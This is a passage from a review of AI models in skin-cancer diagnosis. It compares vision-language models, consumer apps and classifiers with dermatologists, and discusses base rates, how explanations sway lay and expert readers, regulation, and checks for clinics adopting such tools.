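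### Vision-language models against dermatologists

Fewer studies compare dermatologists with models that write answers, and most are small. Block and colleagues tested GPT-4V, an early VLM from OpenAI, on the same 125 biopsy-confirmed lesions as their five dermatologists. Each lesion came with a clinical photograph, a dermoscopic image and one sentence about its location. GPT-4V had a sensitivity of 66.7% and a specificity of 79.0%, compared with 87.0% and 63.2% for the dermatologists. Overall accuracy was similar, at 72.8% for GPT-4V and 75.6% for the dermatologists.

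Those figures don't show whether GPT-4V was a worse reader or just a less cautious one. The biopsy decisions are a better test, because one dermatologist matched GPT-4V's rate of unnecessary biopsies.

| Reader | Benign lesions sent for biopsy (of 62) | Malignant lesions sent for biopsy (of 63) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 20 | 45 |
| Dermatologist 4 | 20 | 56 |
| Dermatologist 1 | 18 | 53 |

Dermatologist 4 would have caught 11 more cancers than GPT-4V with the same number of unnecessary biopsies. GPT-4V was therefore worse than this dermatologist at telling which lesions needed a biopsy. Far stronger models have since replaced it, but Lynch found that two of the leading models of October 2026 still missed most melanomas in a difficult sample.

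In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, newer and cheaper models came closer to dermatologists on the patients' own photographs. The experimenters scored each model against two of the three dermatologists at a time, and scored the remaining dermatologist against the same two. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the photographs, did best.

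| Measure of agreement with the other two dermatologists | Held-out dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Any diagnosis on either one's list | 74.4% | 68.4% |
| First choice on either one's list | 58.1% | 55.1% |
| Any diagnosis on both lists | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| First choice matches their joint first choice | 28.6% | 29.1% |

With 78 cases, even the six-point gap could be due to chance, so the study does not show whether Gemini is worse than a dermatologist or as good as one. It does show a large difference between the models and the dermatologists in expressed confidence. The models' confidence ratings for their first choice averaged 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5 and varied little between cases. These ratings had almost no relation to the dermatologists' own confidence, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.18. When Gemini rated a diagnosis 5 out of 5, at least one dermatologist had listed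 it only 67% of the time. Because the models' ratings vary so little, they do not indicate which cases need another question or a biopsy, the steps an expert can take when a case is hard.

Differences between models' results can also come from their inputs rather than their training. *Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Large Language Model* (Mijares, Jairath and colleagues, 2025) compared the dermatology model DermFlow with Claude Sonnet 4 on 68 biopsy-proven lesions. DermFlow received patients' histories and pictures, while Claude received only the pictures, so a lead for DermFlow could come entirely from the histories.

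### When the experts disagree

The dermatologists in Block and colleagues' study made very different decisions about the same pictures. The number of the 62 benign lesions they would have sent for biopsy ranged from 18 to 44. The dermatologist who would have biopsied 44 also caught the most cancers, 60 of 63. Some of the difference is in skill, but much of it must come from how they weigh a missed cancer against an unnecessary biopsy. A model can therefore be better than the average dermatologist while making decisions that no individual dermatologist would agree with.

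Disagreement among doctors also limits any score that treats their opinions as the correct answer, much as wrong labels do. If two equally good dermatologists agree on 28.6% of first choices, as with the patients' photographs, and their wrong answers never coincide, each is right about √0.286 = 53% of the time, and a perfect model would match either of them only that often. This estimate is rough because the experimenters combined two opinions into one reference, but it shows why a score of 29.1% is not as poor as it sounds.

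Dermatologists often make the same mistakes as each other, so scoring a model by its agreement with them rewards it for repeating those mistakes. That score also cannot show whether a model reads photographs better than they do.

Biopsy results are a firmer standard, but pathologists also disagree about moles and melanomas because the two can look alike under the microscope, as Abu-Dayeh, Cazzato and Giubellino (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatopathology*. In one study they review, 11 pathologists who received only sections of slides correctly identified 51.8% of melanomas and 66.5% of moles. In another, 18 international experts reached about 89% and 92%. The studies differed in their cases and readers, so the gap has no single cause, but even the better result leaves about one lesion in ten in dispute. Pathologists also often need clinical information to interpret a slide,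 so the diagnosis a model is expected to match can depend on patient history that the model doesn't have.

### Can more data close the gap?

One view is that models trail experts because they lack the right data, and that the gap will close as they get it. The results in the French examination mostly fit this view. PanDerm did poorly with distant photographs because it had trained on close ones, and it missed melanomas on palms and soles because it had seen few examples. The obvious remedy is to train it on more images of both kinds. The whole-body system shows that a model can compare a patient's moles once it has pictures of them, and the older classifier's 56.7% shows how much image models have already improved. The remaining gap of two points is weak evidence that experts have an ability models can't learn.

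Thomas is less optimistic. He grants that a larger training set might one day carry a model past the experts, but calls this only a hypothesis, because collecting more images with known diagnoses would be very expensive. He adds that the goal keeps shifting because the classification of skin diseases keeps changing. This is a real difficulty, but human experts have to relearn the categories too. A model could be retrained in days if up-to-date labels were available, so his objection is more about the supply of labels than about what a model can learn.

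The other view is that some expertise cannot come from stored images and notes, however many there are. Touch is the usual example, and Salava's argument that nobody can learn it from pictures applies to software as much as to students. A model could use a nurse's or patient's report that a lump feels firm, but someone still has to examine the patient and know what to feel for.

Archives record the results of doctors' choices but often leave out the reasons for them, which can mislead a model trained on them. Suppose 1,000 spots look the same in photographs. A doctor feels them all and biopsies the 100 firm ones, of which 30 are melanomas. The other 900 include nine melanomas that nobody has found yet, so the true rate is 39 in 1,000, or 3.9%. A model trained only on the biopsied spots would learn that spots like these are melanomas 30% of the time. If the archive labelled the other 900 as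 harmless, the model would learn a rate of 3%, and nine of its "harmless" examples would be melanomas. More pictures gathered in the same way would only make the model more confident in the wrong figure.

Better records would solve part of this. If the doctor had written "firm" in the notes and followed up the other 900 patients, a model could learn both the true rate and the importance of touch. The evidence therefore favours the first view for recognising a lesion in a good dermoscopic picture, and PanDerm is already close to the experts at this. Data from ordinary archives will not be enough for deciding what to do next, because a model would have to train on cases that record what the doctor asked, felt and chose, and what later happened to the patients the doctor sent home.

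## Use by patients and doctors

A model that mistakes a melanoma for a harmless mole does harm only if someone relies on the mistake. A patient using the model without a doctor may put off seeing one for months, while a doctor given the same wrong advice can still examine the mole, ask about its history and overrule the model. Several experiments have measured how often doctors overrule such mistakes.

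### Ten apps and a base rate

Murad Alam of Northwestern University led a test, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, of ten skin cancer apps available in April 2026. The team gave each app two photographs from each of 193 patients with at least one confirmed lesion. *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи* (Гоменюк, 2026) reports that sensitivity for cancers and precancers ranged from 42.2% to 96.4%, and specificity from 0% to about 80%. Two apps reached 90% sensitivity and one reached a specificity of about 80%, but no app reached both. Euronews' *AI-powered apps often fail to detect skin cancer, study finds* (2026) reports that none met the benchmarks for accuracy.

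For melanoma alone, the apps' sensitivity ranged from 0% to 100%. The two apps that detected every melanoma had a specificity of at most 15%, so they flagged at least 85 of every 100 lesions that were not melanoma.

An app that returns only a risk level can run on an ordinary classifier instead of a VLM, so results from these apps are a poor guide to how well a chatbot would do with the same photographs.

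Even if an app met both targets, most of its alarms would be false, because most spots that people photograph are harmless. Suppose users check 1,000 lesions, of which 1% are malignant, with an app that has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The app finds nine of the ten cancers. It also flags 20% of the 990 harmless lesions, or 198 false alarms. The second column of the table applies the same app to a specialist clinic where 20% of lesions are malignant.

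| Out of 1,000 lesions | App users (1% malignant) | Specialist clinic (20% malignant) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 9 | 180 |
| Cancers missed | 1 | 20 |
| False alarms | 198 | 160 |
| Chance that a flagged lesion is cancer | 4.3% | 53% |
| Chance that a cleared lesion is cancer | 0.13% | 3.0% |

When an app raises an alarm, the user's estimated chance of having cancer rises from 1% to about 4%. That may justify an appointment, but of the 207 people who would get an alarm among 1,000 users, 198 would not have cancer. An app with the lowest sensitivity in Alam's test would miss about six of the ten cancers among those 1,000 users.

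Whether the app does more good than harm also depends on what its users would have done without it. If all ten people with cancer would have gone to a doctor anyway, the app leads to no extra diagnoses and may delay treatment for one of them. If none of them would have gone, it sends nine of them to a doctor. A test on stored photographs cannot distinguish these cases.

In 2019, a large Dutch insurer offered more than 2.2 million customers free use of SkinVision, a skin cancer app. Researchers matched each adult who used it to check a suspicious lesion with three similar customers who had not, and compared their insurance claims. Dermatology Times reports that app users went on to have more claims for premalignant lesions than the matched customers. The app may have led people to get dangerous spots treated early, or to get treatment for spots that would never have harmed them. Users may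 also have been more worried about a spot to begin with, and matching on insurance records can't fully correct for that.

The SkinVision app had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78% in two earlier studies with 252 lesions. Physics World's *smartphone apps fall short on skin cancer diagnosis* (2020) reports that the reviewers of those studies expected worse results in practice, because the studies were small and did not test the app as people would use it.

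An app can also do well on average but poorly on dangerous diseases. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a meta-analysis, describes a test of the consumer app Aysa in a semiurban part of India. The app's sensitivity was 86.1% across 12 groups of skin disease, with a case counted as correct if the right group was among the first three suggestions. For malignant tumours, the app's top suggestion was right only 10% of the time.

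A patient's account of their symptoms can also mislead a chatbot. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested models on invented back-pain cases in which the patient's account pointed to one diagnosis and a second required the scan. The models identified the first but missed the second or got it wrong. The paper warns that a patient with a broken vertebra who describes something like a muscle strain might never hear about the fracture. Someone who tells a chatbot that a mole has "always been there" could mislead it in the same way, although the test did not cover skin.

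### Written explanations and lay readers

Xu, Hu and colleagues (*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, 2025) tested whether a fluent explanation helps people to judge AI advice. They asked 623 people with no medical background to label 12 photographs each as melanoma or mole, with and without AI help. The team chose the photographs so that a classifier's predictions were correct for ten and wrong for two of each participant's photographs. Some participants received only the prediction and its confidence. Others also received a heat map of the important areas, a set of similar pictures, or an explanation written by GPT-4V. GPT-4V had to explain the classifier's prediction, so its explanation supported the wrong diagnosis whenever the classifier was wrong.

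The table gives the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

| Form of help | AI right | AI wrong | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. They also had the best average, because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with the bare prediction, the explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. It therefore comes out ahead whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time:

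4.8a = 6.5(1 − a), so a = 0.575

A developer who looks only at average accuracy will choose the written explanation, although it misled people most when the AI was wrong.

With all kinds of help combined, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The classifier alone scored 83.3%, so participants would have done better by copying it every time. Most of the gain came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points. Since melanomas made up half of the picture pool, the overall gain of six points implies an improvement of only about one point on melanomas.

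GPT-4V seldom described signs that were not in the picture. In one case the classifier had called an irregular but harmless mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles have it too, and a lay reader can't judge how much it should count. When the AI was wrong, written explanations also weakened the link between participants' confidence and their accuracy. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

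GPT-4V dates from 2023. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but its explanations for the remaining ones might be even more persuasive.

### Doctors with a suggested diagnosis

Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) ran the largest experiment on doctors, reported in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*. They recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors from 39 countries. Each doctor saw single photographs of inflammatory-looking skin diseases, with no patient history, and typed up to three diagnoses. A classifier then suggested one disease, and the doctor could make it their first choice, add it to the list or ignore it.

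The classifier was right 47% of the time. The results below are for the eight main diseases.

| | First choice, alone | First choice, with AI | Anywhere on the list, alone | Anywhere on the list, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 27% | 36% | 37% | 60% |
| Primary care doctors | 13% | 22% | 17% | 47% |

The doctors scored low partly because they had only one picture and no list of options, and several of the diseases are hard to recognise. The classifier had only nine categories to choose from.

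Wrong suggestions did little measurable harm. When the AI was wrong, the accuracy of both groups' first choices fell by 1.2 percentage points, which could be chance, and doctors replaced a correct first choice with the wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. But when the correct diagnosis wasn't on their list, dermatologists made the wrong suggestion their first choice 10% of the time, and primary care doctors did so 14% of the time.

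Doctors in the experiment could judge how far to trust the AI more easily than they could in a clinic, because they were told it was imperfect and learned the correct diagnosis after every picture. In a clinic, a doctor may wait weeks for a biopsy result, or may never learn what happened to a patient who went home.

The team also found that, without help, both groups were about four points less accurate on dark skin (types V and VI) than on lighter skin. The classifier was about equally accurate on both. Its suggestions made primary care doctors more accurate on both, but widened the gap by five points. Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin, which would make it harder for them to decide whether to accept a suggestion. The team found no significant widening among dermatologists. In the experiment with lay people, AI help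 cut the gap from 3.3 points to 1.7.

Dermatologists were also less likely to recommend a biopsy on dark skin for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer that can resemble eczema. A tool that improves only diagnosis might leave part of that gap in place.

Xu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 153 primary care doctors, who had to name the disease in free text. AI help raised the accuracy of their first choice by 21.5 percentage points, from 11.5% to about 33%. Unlike lay people, the doctors gained most from the prediction alone and least from written explanations, and wrong advice did them little harm. Xu, quoted by Zewe, explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it.

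That explanation is plausible, but the doctors' accuracy also had much less room to fall. They started at 11.5%, so they could lose at most 11.5 points, whereas the lay participants started near 70% on an easier question. Xu and colleagues say the two experiments are not directly comparable. Wrong advice still affected the doctors, who, like the lay participants, did worse with it if they saw it before making their own diagnosis. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* says that fluent explanations become much less persuasive with clinical training but still have some effect.

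### When specialists trust a wrong answer

Dermatologists also respond to explanations. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes the design of a 2024 study in which 116 clinicians diagnosed the same dermoscopic images three times: alone, then with an AI diagnosis, and then with the diagnosis plus an explanation that named the signs and marked them on the picture. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that the explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the same lesions for a third time.

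*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a later study of 76 dermatologists, reports that adding explanations raised balanced accuracy from 79.9% with the AI diagnosis alone to 82.7%. Of the 76, 34 improved and 20 got worse. The explanations in the 2024 study came from a classifier trained on signs that dermatologists had marked, so they were tied more closely to the image than a VLM's free text is.

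Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, looked more closely at what happens when the AI is wrong. They built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. The 46 participating physicians, nearly all fully trained dermatologists, each answered 16 written multiple-choice questions. They then read CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and could change their own answer.

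Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Their behaviour differed greatly depending on whether they thought at least one source supported CORA's answer.

| Situation | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
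| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

So even specialists gave up a correct answer about two times in three when a wrong one seemed well sourced. The numbers are small, and the team did not assign support at random, so a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. The questions also contained no images. A photograph would give a dermatologist independent evidence to check the text against, which might make a wrong answer easier to resist.

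Reading a VLM's explanation carefully may not be enough to catch a mistake, because the explanation can accurately describe a disease the patient doesn't have. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, dermatologists often rated the factual accuracy of LLaVA-Med's and MedGemma's reasoning near the top of the scale, whether or not the diagnosis was right.

Still, VLMs seem to help doctors more than they hurt them on average. *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?* (Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review across medicine, concludes that physicians with a VLM were more accurate than those without one. The evidence on VLMs working alone was mixed.

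### A trial that counted missed cancers

All the experiments with doctors described so far used stored cases, so nobody's treatment depended on the answers. The evidence for AI in breast screening is much stronger. A Swedish trial, published by Gommers and colleagues in *The Lancet* in January 2026, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. The AI was a narrow system for mammograms and did not converse. Radiologists who used it detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual pair of radiologists, without raising more false alarms.

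The trial also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include those that screening missed. The AI group had 12% fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. The skin experiments lack this kind of outcome because a wrong answer in them has no consequences to follow up.

Trials like this have to be large because missed cancers are rare. Suppose that doctors without AI miss two melanomas per 1,000 patients and that AI help would halve the number. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level, each group needs

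(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.002 × 0.998 + 0.001 × 0.999) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500 patients

or 47,000 in all. Smaller studies can still measure sensitivity among lesions that a doctor already suspects. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a Swedish study in which primary care doctors with a smartphone app caught every invasive melanoma. That is encouraging, but it does not reveal how many patients would have been harmed without the app.

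### What regulators have authorised

Regulators authorise a medical device for a stated use, and evidence for one use may not support another. Xu and colleagues name two skin devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, DermaSensor and Nevisense. DermaSensor measures how a lesion scatters light, and Nevisense measures how it conducts a weak electric current. Both are for doctors examining a lesion they already find suspicious. Neither device is a VLM or works from an ordinary photograph. If patients used one on any spot they chose, a much larger share of its alarms would be false, even if it performed equally well, as in the base-rate example.

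In 2020, according to Physics World, skin cancer apps in Europe could carry the CE mark as class 1 devices, the low-risk class that includes plasters and reading glasses. No such app had US approval at the time. The EU has since introduced stricter rules that put most diagnostic software in higher classes, with a transition period for older products. A task force of the European Academy of Dermatology and Venereology recently reviewed the skin apps in Apple's and Google's stores and found gaps in CE marking and clinical evidence, according to Dermatology Times. Only 20% of the apps had links to research indexed in PubMed. The evidence included five randomised trials and six studies of apps after release.

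Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Autonomer KI-Agent könnte Kapazitäten für Tausende dermatologischer Termine schaffen* (2026) describes British software that judges from dermoscopic photographs how urgently a clinic should investigate suspicious lesions. If it considers a patient's lesions harmless, it may send the patient home with safety advice and no check by a doctor. This could free thousands of appointments. But if the software clears a melanoma, the mistake will go unnoticed until the patient sees a change and comes back, so the quality of the safety advice matters almost as much as the software's sensitivity. The software's published task, sorting lesions by urgency, does not require a VLM that writes answers.

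General-purpose VLMs fall largely outside this regulatory system. Companies offer them for all kinds of questions, so a patient can ask one about a mole even if no regulator has assessed it for that purpose. SkinGPT-4's developers described it in a published article as a tool for self-diagnosis, but publication does not authorise it for that use.

### Checks before a clinic begins

A clinic that is considering a model should first test it on its own patients, using photographs from its own cameras and lesions with confirmed diagnoses. The number of cancers in the test matters more than the number of pictures. If a model's true sensitivity were 95%, the chance that it would find all of 59 melanomas is

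0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%

so a clinic needs at least 59 melanomas, and no misses, to be reasonably sure that sensitivity is above 95%. If 5% of its suspicious lesions are melanomas, it will have to collect about 1,180 lesions to find that many. Smaller clinics could pool their cases, provided that they also check whether results differ between sites. They should count results separately for dark skin and for sites such as palms and soles, where the totals will be small and the uncertainty large.

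The test should then include the doctors who will use the model. Groh and colleagues' classifier was about equally accurate across skin tones, yet it widened the accuracy gap between skin tones among primary care doctors. A test of the classifier alone would have missed that. Their experiment also reversed the order of three buttons on the screen. When "Update my top prediction" was at the bottom instead of the top, doctors chose it nine percentage points less often. The accuracy of their first choices was also 12 points lower for dermatologists and seven points lower for primary care doctors. The clinic should therefore test the screen its doctors will use.

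Doctors should record their own diagnosis before seeing the model's. Zewe reports that the researchers recommend something similar, with the AI then suggesting other conditions to consider. Recording the doctor's diagnosis first also lets the clinic count how often the advice corrected a doctor and how often it led one to abandon a correct diagnosis. Some test cases should include deliberately wrong advice with a convincing explanation, since doctors get little practice rejecting advice from a model that is usually right. Others should have a blank or missing photograph, because some VLMs give a diagnosis even then.

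The clinic also needs enough appointments to handle the extra alarms and someone responsible for reviewing them. It should record which version of the model it tested and repeat the test when the supplier changes the model. It should also follow up a sample of the patients it sent home, for example by photographing their lesions again after three months, because patients who never return would otherwise count as correctly cleared.
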